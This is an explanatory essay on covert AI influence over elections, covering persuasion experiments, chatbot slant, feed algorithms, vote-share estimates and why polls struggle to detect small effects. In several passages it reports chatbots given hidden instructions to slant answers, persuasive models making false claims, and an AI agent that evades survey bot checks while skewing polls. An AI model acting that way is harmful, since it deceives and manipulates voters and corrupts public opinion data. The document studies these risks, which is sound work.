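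Trends also need careful reading, because the rate of false claims can rise when chatbots answer more prompts. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) notes that NewsGuard's rate for false news claims in general rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over that year, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the prompts they did answer, the rate rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase.

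Propaganda can enter a chatbot through its training data as well as through web search. Waight and colleagues (2025) searched a large public collection of training text and found that material from Chinese state media made up about 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents. When they trained a small model further on such material, it described China's government more favourably. Commercial chatbots also described the government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The small-model experiment shows that training on state media can produce a favourable slant, but the difference between languages in commercial chatbots might also come from censorship of other Chinese-language text.

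Chatbots also cite state media openly. Forum AI found that about 15% of answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet. Claude cited China's Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has. A citation doesn't mean that the answer adopted the outlet's opinions, and it's hard to see what harm the Global Times citation did. But several large news organisations now block AI companies from reading their sites, so publishers that want to be read make up more of what chatbots can cite.

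Auditors can often tell whether a slant comes from web pages or from the chatbot itself by asking the same question with web search on and off. If the slant disappears when search is off, it came from the pages the chatbot retrieved, and the auditor can look up who published them. If it remains, it came from the training or the company's instructions, which outsiders can seldom inspect.

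## How far can an AI system move the people who use it?

An audit can show that a chatbot favours one side, but not whether its answers change anyone's mind. Researchers can test that with a randomised experiment. They randomly assign people to discuss either politics with a persuasive chatbot or a neutral topic with a chatbot, so any differences between the groups beforehand are due to chance. The neutral group provides an estimate of what the other group's views would have been without the persuasion. Levin had to estimate this counterfactual with a regression, and Eady and colleagues lacked it when they studied Russian tweets.

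Most of these experiments use chatbots that openly argue for a side. They show what AI persuasion can do when people pay attention to it. Only a few hide the slant, as covert influence would.

### Chatbots that argue openly

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their article, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of preference, and Harris supporters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points. The effect was probably smaller in the US partly because few voters had much left to learn about Trump.

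*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the American conversations took about six minutes and that the 3.9-point effect was roughly four times the average for political advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiment doesn't show how much a chatbot would persuade people who didn't know it was trying to.

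Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In their experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, a persuasive conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with the control group.

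Arguing with facts and evidence was the most effective rhetorical strategy. Models told to use it moved users by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the user added 0.4 points, surprisingly little given how much people worry about tailored propaganda. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by more than three points, apparently because OpenAI had refined them differently afterwards.

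The team also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. Covert operators could use the same method on their own computers.

More persuasive models were often less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. Asking a model for more facts seems to make those facts less accurate. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts,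 and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to an AI system's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's larger British samples make the conversational advantage more credible, at least for long exchanges full of facts.

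### Is AI more persuasive than people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of professional canvassers and elite debaters. AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. It beat the debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research.

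Most of this advantage came from the amount the AI could write. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. A covert account would face similar limits, because an AI posing as an ordinary person has to write like one. It would probably lose its advantage over a skilled human, but its operator could run thousands of copies.

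*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with campaign advertising. Conversations with chatbots raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants living in the state by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. The video lasted at most a minute, though, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, so some of the AI's larger effect may come from holding people's attention for longer. The study also casts doubt on whether using facts always makes AI more persuasive, since instructions to use them cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

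### What does a point mean?

These experiments report their results in points, but the points measure different things.

| What people did after the conversation | What the effect measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Placed themselves between Trump and Harris | Average position from 0 to 100, among likely Trump voters | 3.9 points |
| Rated a British policy statement | Average agreement from 0 to 100 | 9.4 points |
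| Answered a question about college fees for immigrants | Share of people who expressed any support | 20 percentage points |
| Had the chance to sign a real petition | Share of people who signed | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two studies |
| Had the chance to give away part of a £1 bonus | Average share of the bonus given to charity | 21 percentage points |

None of these results measures actual votes. Suppose 100 likely Trump voters all start at 2 on a scale where 0 means certain to choose Trump and 100 means certain to choose Harris. If each of them moves to 5.9, the average rises by 3.9 points and they all still vote for Trump. If four of them move to 100 and the others stay at 2, the average also rises by about 3.9 points, but Trump loses four votes. The reported average is consistent with both cases. A voter who tells a survey that she has warmed to Harris could also change her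 mind again before she votes.

The petition results come from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). To sign, people had to give their names and email addresses on a separate website, which is a better sign of commitment than moving a slider. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

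Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two kinds of effect, but they compared only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other. A correlation of 0.18 across eight conditions has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship could still exist. The poor performance of facts is stronger evidence than the lack of a correlation.

AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. In an election, AI might therefore be better at getting a party's supporters to vote than at converting its opponents. This is a guess, because signing a petition takes less effort than voting.

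### How long do the effects last?

In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained when the researchers asked again a month later.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their comparison of AI with expert human persuaders by asking 2,782 participants about the same issues five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An AI fundraising conversation had also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but after four and a half months the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

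The small effect that remained after months suggests that some people had changed their minds, since people who had only said what the researchers wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep it up. For anyone planning a campaign, the fading matters more, because a single conversation in spring would leave little trace by November. A slanted chatbot that someone consults every week could renew the effect each time, but the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations about the same subject add up.

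### When nobody declares the slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, came closer to testing covert influence. They gave GPT-3.5, already an old model, hidden instructions to answer as a liberal or as a conservative, and left a third version neutral. The 299 participants, who knew only that they would be using AI, asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They then played a mayor dividing money among four public services.

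The model's hidden slant changed how participants divided the budget. Democrats who consulted the conservative model took 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who consulted the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and gave education 5.0 more. Nearly half the participants asked the model for its opinion during this task, much as many users of real chatbots ask for advice.

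The results were less even on the obscure subjects. On those that liberals usually favour, the supposedly neutral model moved people towards the liberal side, and the liberal model added nothing to that effect. A researcher who had compared only those two models might have concluded that a liberal slant was harmless. Experimenters, like auditors, therefore have difficulty choosing a neutral baseline.

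Writing assistants can influence people less visibly, because the slanted words end up in the user's own text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that mostly suggested text for one side. Independent judges found that the slant affected the opinions in the posts. The slant also shifted the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

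*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an AI system can influence people who never accept a claim they disagree with. The writers in the study took up only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from a set that an opinionated assistant had already filtered. An assistant could similarly steer a voter towards writing about crime rather than hospitals without changing her views on either. This mechanism is plausible but unproven, because the study describes how people wrote and doesn't establish cause and effect.

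### Do warnings and labels protect people?

People who notice that a model is slanted may still be influenced by it. In the experiment with hidden instructions, 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them. But only about 100 people noticed, and noticing was not randomly assigned, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did randomly assign warnings in their experiments with slanted writing assistants. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes.

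Warnings about a chatbot's political bias work better when they name the party the user opposes. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's head with a politician from that party. This reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and these participants wrote more and argued back more. A general notice that AI models have biases reduced persuasion less.

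Nearly three quarters of the effect remained despite the warning. The warning also made people resist a chatbot instructed to tell the truth, so a politician could use it to discredit accurate answers. And someone has to know about a slant before they can warn others about it.

Labels that only identify a message as AI-written seem even weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not reduce persuasion. In their own experiments, people were also poor judges of accuracy. Whether they thought the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

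### Feeds that choose what people see

An AI system can also influence people by choosing the order of posts in their feeds, without writing anything itself. Users see the posts but not the ranking rules. Experiments on feeds are closer to ordinary life than chatbot experiments because participants keep using their own accounts.

Around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to switch thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. After three months, they found no significant change in political attitudes. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the study to reduce unreliable news, so the algorithmic feed in the study differed somewhat from its normal one.

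In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) got a different result on X. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with.

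The algorithm probably led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This could also help explain the result at Meta, because researchers there tested only switching the algorithm off. If a feed has already changed whom people follow, removing it shows much less than its full effect. The experiment doesn't show why X's algorithm promoted conservative posts. Someone may have intended it to, or it may have promoted them just because they kept people on the site.

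Researchers can sometimes measure how a feed affects its users without the platform's help. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 campaign. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved them up or down. After ten days, feelings toward the other party had warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer of these posts, and cooled by about the same amount among those who saw more. Outside researchers could test other suspected slants the same way, although a browser extension can't change what people see in the phone app.

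### How much survives in ordinary life?

Nearly all the chatbot experiments paid people to take part, whereas voters at home can leave a conversation after one sentence or never start it. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have. In a later study, they add that audience size usually varies far more than the persuasiveness of messages, so how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

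A campaign that has to recruit its audience moves average opinion very little if few people take part. Suppose a campaign texts all 10,000 voters in Harwick and 300 of them stay for a full conversation. If the conversations move those 300 by 12.9 points, the town's average rises by 0.39 points that day. If the effect then fades as it did in the 2026 follow-up, less than 0.06 points remain several months later.

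CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of midterm campaigns that had AI agents text voters, ask what they cared about and sometimes try to change their minds. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat. The agents could hold thousands of conversations a day. To test whether these conversations persuade voters, a campaign could choose at random which voters to text, then survey everyone, including those it didn't text and those who never replied.

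People may resent hearing from a campaign's chatbot without refusing to engage with it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign they disagreed with, through either a person or a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, people rated contact through a chatbot as less acceptable than contact through a person, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. Using a chatbot also lowered their opinion of the organisation responsible, but made practically no difference to how willing they said they were to take part.

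Nobody in that study received a message, so it can't show how many people would reply to one. Its findings still give campaigns another reason to hide their use of AI.

There is more reason to take the laboratory effects seriously for a chatbot that people already use. Its owner doesn't have to recruit an audience or keep anyone talking, because users arrive with their own questions. Opposing campaigns also can't answer a slant they don't know about the way they answer each other's advertisements. But a real user may ask one quick question about a candidate and leave, and a chatbot slanted mildly enough to escape notice would probably persuade less than one instructed to win the argument.

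The laboratory figures are therefore best treated as close to an upper limit for a single conversation. They are a poor guide to the effect of months of mildly slanted answers, which might each persuade less but reach the same people repeatedly. The X experiment comes closest to testing this kind of exposure, and it found that several weeks of content chosen by an algorithm can shift some political opinions without changing party loyalty.

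## Would the effect show up in election results or opinion polls?

A chatbot that persuades many of its users may still change the total vote by too little for anyone to notice. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × share of their conversations that are slanted × average change in the chance of voting for the favoured side

The last number is the change in votes, not in points on an attitude scale, that remains on election day. Nobody has measured it for a chatbot, so any value is a guess. The formula also assumes that a voter who gets slanted answers in half her conversations shifts half as much as one who gets them every time.

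### How many voters do chatbots reach?

The best figure for the United States comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 people on 12–18 October 2026, in which 8% of adults said they used AI chatbots for election information (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). A local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), gives more detail. Among these users, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard. Only 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, or about 3% of all adults. Adults under 50 were more likely to use chatbots this way (11%) than older adults (4%). Since older Americans vote at higher rates, the share among actual voters may be slightly below 8%.

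Surveys that ask whether people plan to use chatbots give higher figures. In May 2026, 15% of 1,892 registered voters said they were likely to use one to learn about candidates, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). A survey by a political consultants' foundation put the share at one in five, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Pew's question about actual use is the better guide, because people often don't do what they tell pollsters they will. In the May poll, only 9% of undecided voters expected to use a chatbot, so the voters most open to persuasion may be among the hardest for chatbots to reach.

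Political conversations make up a small share of chatbot use. Bode and Groome report that researchers at New York University found 5–18% of queries in their datasets were political, and that users asked for facts much more often than for judgements. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations, under a definition broad enough to include help with a government form. Neither study's data represents all users. At the NYU rates, someone who sends a chatbot five queries a day would ask about politics roughly two to six times a week.

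AI summaries at the top of search results reach far more people than chatbots do. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes. In the consultants' survey, about 40% of respondents had received election details from one. But a summary is only a few sentences, which the reader may skip, so it probably persuades less than a conversation does.

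### A worked estimate

Suppose chatbots reach 8% of voters, every conversation is slanted, and each user becomes two percentage points more likely to vote for the favoured party. The party's vote share then rises by 0.08 × 1 × 2 = 0.16 points. In an electorate of 100 million, that is 160,000 votes. The table changes one or more of these assumptions. All the figures in the fourth column are guesses.

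| Case | Voters reached | Conversations or summaries slanted | Average change per person | Change in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask a chatbot about the election | 8% | 100% | 2 points | 0.16 points |
| The same people, with a slant in one conversation in ten | 8% | 10% | 2 points | 0.016 points |
| People who get election details from an AI search summary | 40% | 100% | 0.2 points | 0.08 points |
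| Daily chatbot users, if small effects build up | 24% | 100% | 3 points | 0.72 points |

The last row uses a figure from Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). The row's three-point effect comes from a simple model of repeated use. If each week's conversations add 0.3 points and 90% of the accumulated effect remains the following week, the total approaches 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 3 points after several months. If only half remains each week, the total never exceeds 0.6 points and the vote share changes by 0.14 points. How fast the effects fade therefore matters as much as their initial size.

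The effect also depends on how many products share the slant. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 49% of US adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT, so a slant in ChatGPT could reach about nine in ten chatbot users. The same slant in a product used by a tenth of chatbot users would have an effect of 0.016 points instead of 0.16. If two equally popular chatbots leaned equally far in opposite directions, the net effect would be zero even though both had changed people's votes.

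The formula also implies that a slant rare enough for auditors to miss easily would shift few votes. If only one conversation in a thousand is slanted, the 160,000 votes in the first row fall to 160. That many would matter only if all the affected voters lived in a place with an exceptionally close race.

If a party gains 0.16 points and all the extra votes come from the opposing party, the gap between them changes by 0.32 points. That is more than Trump's margin of about 0.2 points in Michigan in 2016.

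A campaign that has to recruit people to talk to its chatbot would reach far fewer people. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages in a conversation with the chatbot. The researchers assumed that a conversation wins over five people in every hundred, because support for their test policy was still about five percentage points higher a month later. Showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would then yield about 57,000 votes, equal to 0.04% of the people who saw it.

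Even that may be too high, because agreeing with a policy isn't the same as voting for a candidate. The team asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in real life, and their median answer was 14%. If the same applied to chatbots, the 57,000 votes would fall to about 8,000. A two-point effect in real life would require an effect of about 14 points in a survey experiment.

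The experts' answers also undermine the paper's comparison of costs. Chen and colleagues estimate $48–74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot and $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that only 1% of the laboratory effect survives for advertisements, which is the lowest answer any expert gave, and that all of it survives for the chatbot. With the median answer of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

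### How many people would a study need?

Suppose researchers could survey two electorates that were identical except that one had slanted chatbots. A standard formula gives the number of people they would need in each sample:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the favoured party's support, about 0.5 in a close race, and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of size d at 80%. To detect a difference of 0.16 percentage points (d = 0.0016), the researchers would need about 1.5 million people in each sample.

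Comparing only chatbot users makes the effect much easier to detect. The difference between users exposed to the slant and similar users who weren't is the full two points, and 9,800 people in each group are enough to detect it. The first comparison needs far more people because 92% of each sample never asked a chatbot about the election, so their votes add chance variation and provide no information about the slant.

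But to find 9,800 users for each group, or 19,600 in all, researchers would still have to question a random sample of about 245,000 adults. Pew's October survey included 427 such users. Even if half of them had used a slanted chatbot and half a fair one, a survey of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more.

### Polls miss by more than the effect

The calculation above counts only the chance variation from sampling voters, but real polls have other errors too. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level American elections with the results. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the polls' published margins of error implied.

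On average, all the polls of a given election shared an error of about two points. Pollsters can reduce chance variation by questioning more people, but they can't remove a shared error that way. A survey of 1.5 million voters could still be two points out, which is more than twelve times the effect in the worked example. Comparing two surveys helps only if the shared error is nearly the same in both.

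Polls share errors partly because pollsters have to guess who will vote. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) explains that people are bad at predicting their own behaviour and tend to report what they hope to do. Many people also refuse to take part. In Pew's October survey, the response rate was 88% among the panel members Pew approached, but 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it.

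An election result has no sampling error, because officials count every vote, but it is hard to know what the result would have been without the covert influence. In Harwick, Ortiz won exactly 48.5%. If the last poll had put her on 50.5%, the two-point gap would not show that the hospital posts reduced her vote, because a poll can easily miss by that much when nobody has interfered.

### How economists found an effect this small

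Researchers can sometimes detect a shift of this size. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the spread of the conservative channel added 0.15–0.2 points to the Republican share of the national vote in the 2000 presidential election, or about 200,000 votes. That is almost the same as the worked example for chatbots. They thought the effect was probably decisive, since George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

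They could find it because Fox News didn't arrive everywhere at once. The channel launched in October 1996 and had to persuade each cable company to carry it. By November 2000 it was available in about a fifth of the 9,256 towns they studied. Whether a town had it depended partly on which company happened to own the local cables. AT&T Broadband offered it in 32.5% of its towns and Adelphia, which signed later, in 7.5%. The economists compared how the Republican vote changed from 1996 to 2000 in towns with and without the channel:

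effect = change in towns with Fox News − change in towns without it

DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in towns where Fox News was available. They gave towns with more voters more weight and compared towns in the same congressional district or county with similar populations and cable systems. The raw averages are misleading because towns with the channel were larger and more urban, with bigger cable systems. The average Republican share rose by 5.9 points in towns with Fox News and by 7.1 in towns without it, which suggests that the channel reduced the Republican share by 1.2 points.

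They also checked whether the towns that later received Fox News were already moving towards the Republicans. They found no such trend from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996, before the channel could have had an effect. This is good evidence that the channel caused the change, although an earlier draft of the paper found no effect. Estimates this small can depend heavily on the data and the method.

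The effect per viewer is much less certain than the effect per town. If a viewer is anyone who remembers watching Fox News in the past week, the channel persuaded 3–8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. If a viewer is someone whose diary recorded at least half an hour of continuous watching, the figure is 11–28%. Studies of chatbots would face the same ambiguity, because someone who once asked for a candidate's age and someone who discussed the race every evening could both count as users.

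A chatbot effect of 0.16 points would be harder to find than the Fox News effect, even with an equally good comparison, because the shift in towns that received Fox News was about two and a half to four times as large. Nearly every town also has access to the same chatbots, which leaves few towns without them to compare against.

### Are there similar opportunities with AI?

Companies often release a product in some countries, languages or subscription plans before others. Researchers can then compare the groups that got it early with those that got it late, provided the company didn't choose the early ones for reasons related to politics. Access to AI summaries already varies somewhat by language. Kevin Greene's tests, which Bode and Groome summarise, showed that the language of an election question affected whether Google offered a summary. But people who search in Spanish differ politically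 from people who search in English, so researchers would need to track how each group's views changed after a summary appeared or disappeared.

A change of default model could work better. If a company moves a random 10% of its users to a new model first, the other 90% are a good comparison group until they are moved too. If it moves everyone on the same day, a change in their opinions might be due to that day's news. Phone makers create a similar opportunity when they change the assistant on one brand of phone but not another, although the owners of different brands also differ.

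Chatbot outages affect people more or less at random, but most end within hours. Researchers could use an outage on election day to test whether access to a chatbot matters that day, for example to people looking for their polling place. But an outage doesn't erase what users have already read, so researchers can't use it to measure the effect of months of slanted answers.

National bans last longer. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban to compare more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who shared code on GitHub. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half over the first two business days, then recovered. The result is fragile because three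 other measures of activity showed no clear change, and Italians who listed no organisation showed none either.

The ban stopped working as an experiment within days, because Italians quickly turned to tools that disguise a user's location and the supposedly unexposed group regained access. This matters for studying politics because programmers' output can change in two days, but political opinions usually take longer. A government that bans a chatbot shortly before an election might also have political reasons for the timing, in which case the ban would not be independent of the result.

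No study appears to have used a natural experiment to measure a chatbot's effect on votes. Zu's paper is the closest in subject, but it measures how an election result affected conversations with chatbots. It compares conversations just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner on 6 November 2024. Americans expressed more opinions, more emotion and more extreme positions afterwards, though they did not discuss politics with chatbots much more often. Conversations elsewhere showed no comparable shift. If a debate or scandal changes both what people ask a chatbot and how they plan to vote, researchers could wrongly attribute the event's effect to the chatbot.

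### What spoils the comparison

People choose their chatbots, which creates selection bias. If conservatives prefer Grok because of its owner, its users will vote more Republican than ChatGPT's users even if neither product changes anybody's mind.

Users also talk to people who don't use chatbots, so a slant can reach both groups, and comparing them can understate its effect. Suppose a slant moves users (8% of voters) by two points, and their conversations with friends and relatives move everyone else by 0.1 points. The total shift is 0.08 × 2 + 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.25 points. Researchers who compare users with non-users would find a gap of 1.9 points, multiply it by 8%, and report 0.15, missing 40% of the effect. Comparing whole towns, as in the Fox News study, captures the effect of conversations within a town but not between towns.

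Rival influences can also cancel each other out. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, possibly because competing channels limited what one of them could do. A campaign that sees its support slipping among young voters might spend more on advertisements to them without knowing that a chatbot caused the problem. If the advertisements win those voters back, the chatbot's effect won't be visible in the polls or the result. The chatbot would still have had an effect, because without it the campaign would have won more votes or saved its money.

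To detect a chatbot that nudges each user towards the party they already support, researchers should measure how far apart the views of the parties' supporters are, not the average view.

### When AI answers the survey

Researchers who survey voters also need to know that their respondents are human. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that fills in online surveys while keeping a consistent invented identity. It passed 99.8% of the standard questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. He also showed that someone could instruct it to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

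Very few fake respondents would be enough to imitate a real effect in a poll. In a race that is tied among real voters, fake respondents who all back one candidate raise her measured support by half their share of the sample. A false shift of 0.16 points would therefore require only 0.32% of the sample to be fake, or about three respondents in every thousand. If 2% were fake, the shift would be one point.

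Most of the danger is in opt-in polls, which let people volunteer, usually for a small payment. Dimock says the fake respondents in these polls, both AI-run accounts and people trying to make money, are increasingly sophisticated and hard to remove. They particularly distort estimates for young and Hispanic adults. Young people are also among the heaviest users of chatbots for election information, and in the May poll voters of colour were more likely than white voters to expect to use one (21% against 12%). Opt-in polls may therefore be least reliable for some of the groups in which a chatbot's effect should be easiest to find.

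Panels that recruit people at random, such as Pew's, are much harder to infiltrate because an AI agent can't simply sign up. But a real member could still ask a chatbot to fill in the questionnaire. If enough people did this, the chatbot's slant would appear in the poll as public opinion, even if nobody's views had changed.

Fake respondents can't affect the official vote count. If polls moved towards a party but the vote did not, fake respondents could be the cause, but so could an ordinary polling error of two or three points. There is no official count of public opinion on a tariff or a war, so researchers have nothing similar to check those polls against.

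### When nobody is unexposed

A large effect could also go undetected if it reached everyone slowly. For example, by 2004 nearly all cable subscribers could watch Fox News, so researchers could no longer measure its effect by comparing places with and without the channel.

Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*, instead compared counties where Fox News had different channel numbers. People flicking through channels tend to watch low-numbered ones for longer, and the number a cable company gave Fox News was unrelated to how the county had voted before the channel existed. The researchers found little effect in 2000 and 2004. In 2016 and 2020, a channel number lower by a typical amount (one standard deviation) added about 0.6 percentage points to the Republican presidential candidate's vote share. This method can show that more viewing led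 to more Republican votes, but not how the country would have voted without the channel.

The closest equivalent for AI might be the order in which a phone or browser lists its assistants, if that order varies for reasons unrelated to politics. Without such an outside cause, comparing heavy and light users would be unreliable because they differ in other ways. Complete non-users are also a poor comparison group, and they are becoming scarcer. Only about a quarter of American adults rarely or never see an AI search summary, and they probably differ from the rest in age and internet use.

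Suppose chatbots draw people towards the same view of a trade policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, opinions start with a standard deviation of 25. Over several years, everyone moves 5% of the way towards 60, which reduces the standard deviation to 23.75. Two good surveys of 5,000 people could detect that change, but they couldn't show whether chatbots had caused it, or whether people had read the same news or seen how the policy worked.

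Researchers could test for an effect by comparing issues. If chatbots favour one answer on rent control but are balanced on daylight saving time, their influence should move opinion only on rent control. But chatbots tend to give one-sided answers where experts already agree, and those experts may also be changing public opinion through newspapers and schools.

An AI company could keep a comparison group by leaving a random 1% of its users on an older model. Among American adults who use ChatGPT, that would be roughly a million people, of whom about 150,000 might ask about an election. Researchers would have to persuade at least 9,800 of them, and as many users of the new model, to say how they voted. The comparison would show how much the new model had changed votes compared with the old one, but not the effect of any slant that both models shared.

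## What records would a monitor need, and who can get them?

An AI company could compare how users of its old and new models voted because its records show who used which version and when. An outside monitor starts with almost none of this information. The table lists the main records that would help prove a case of covert AI influence and who could see them in late 2026.

| Record | What it helps to prove | Who holds it | Can outsiders see it? |
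|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions and hidden instructions | That a chatbot leans, and since when | AI company | Partly. Anyone can question a current model, and xAI and Anthropic publish some instructions |
| Logs of who changed a model, and why | Who caused a slant | AI company | No |
| Conversations | What voters read | Users and AI company | Only those that users donate or make public |
| Usage by place and date | Exposure | AI company | Only occasional totals, mostly for the whole world |
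| Political advertisements and payments | Who paid, and whom the ads reached | Platforms, campaigns and banks | Partly. Bank records usually require an official investigation |
| Removed posts and accounts | That an operation took place, and who ran it | Platforms | Mostly as summaries that the platforms write |

None of these records shows whether a slant changed anyone's vote. Ballots are secret, so researchers still have to ask people how they voted.

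### Europe's right to platform data

The European Union gives researchers an unusually strong legal right to such records. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets extra rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their duties include assessing the risks they pose to elections, keeping a public archive of advertisements and giving researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

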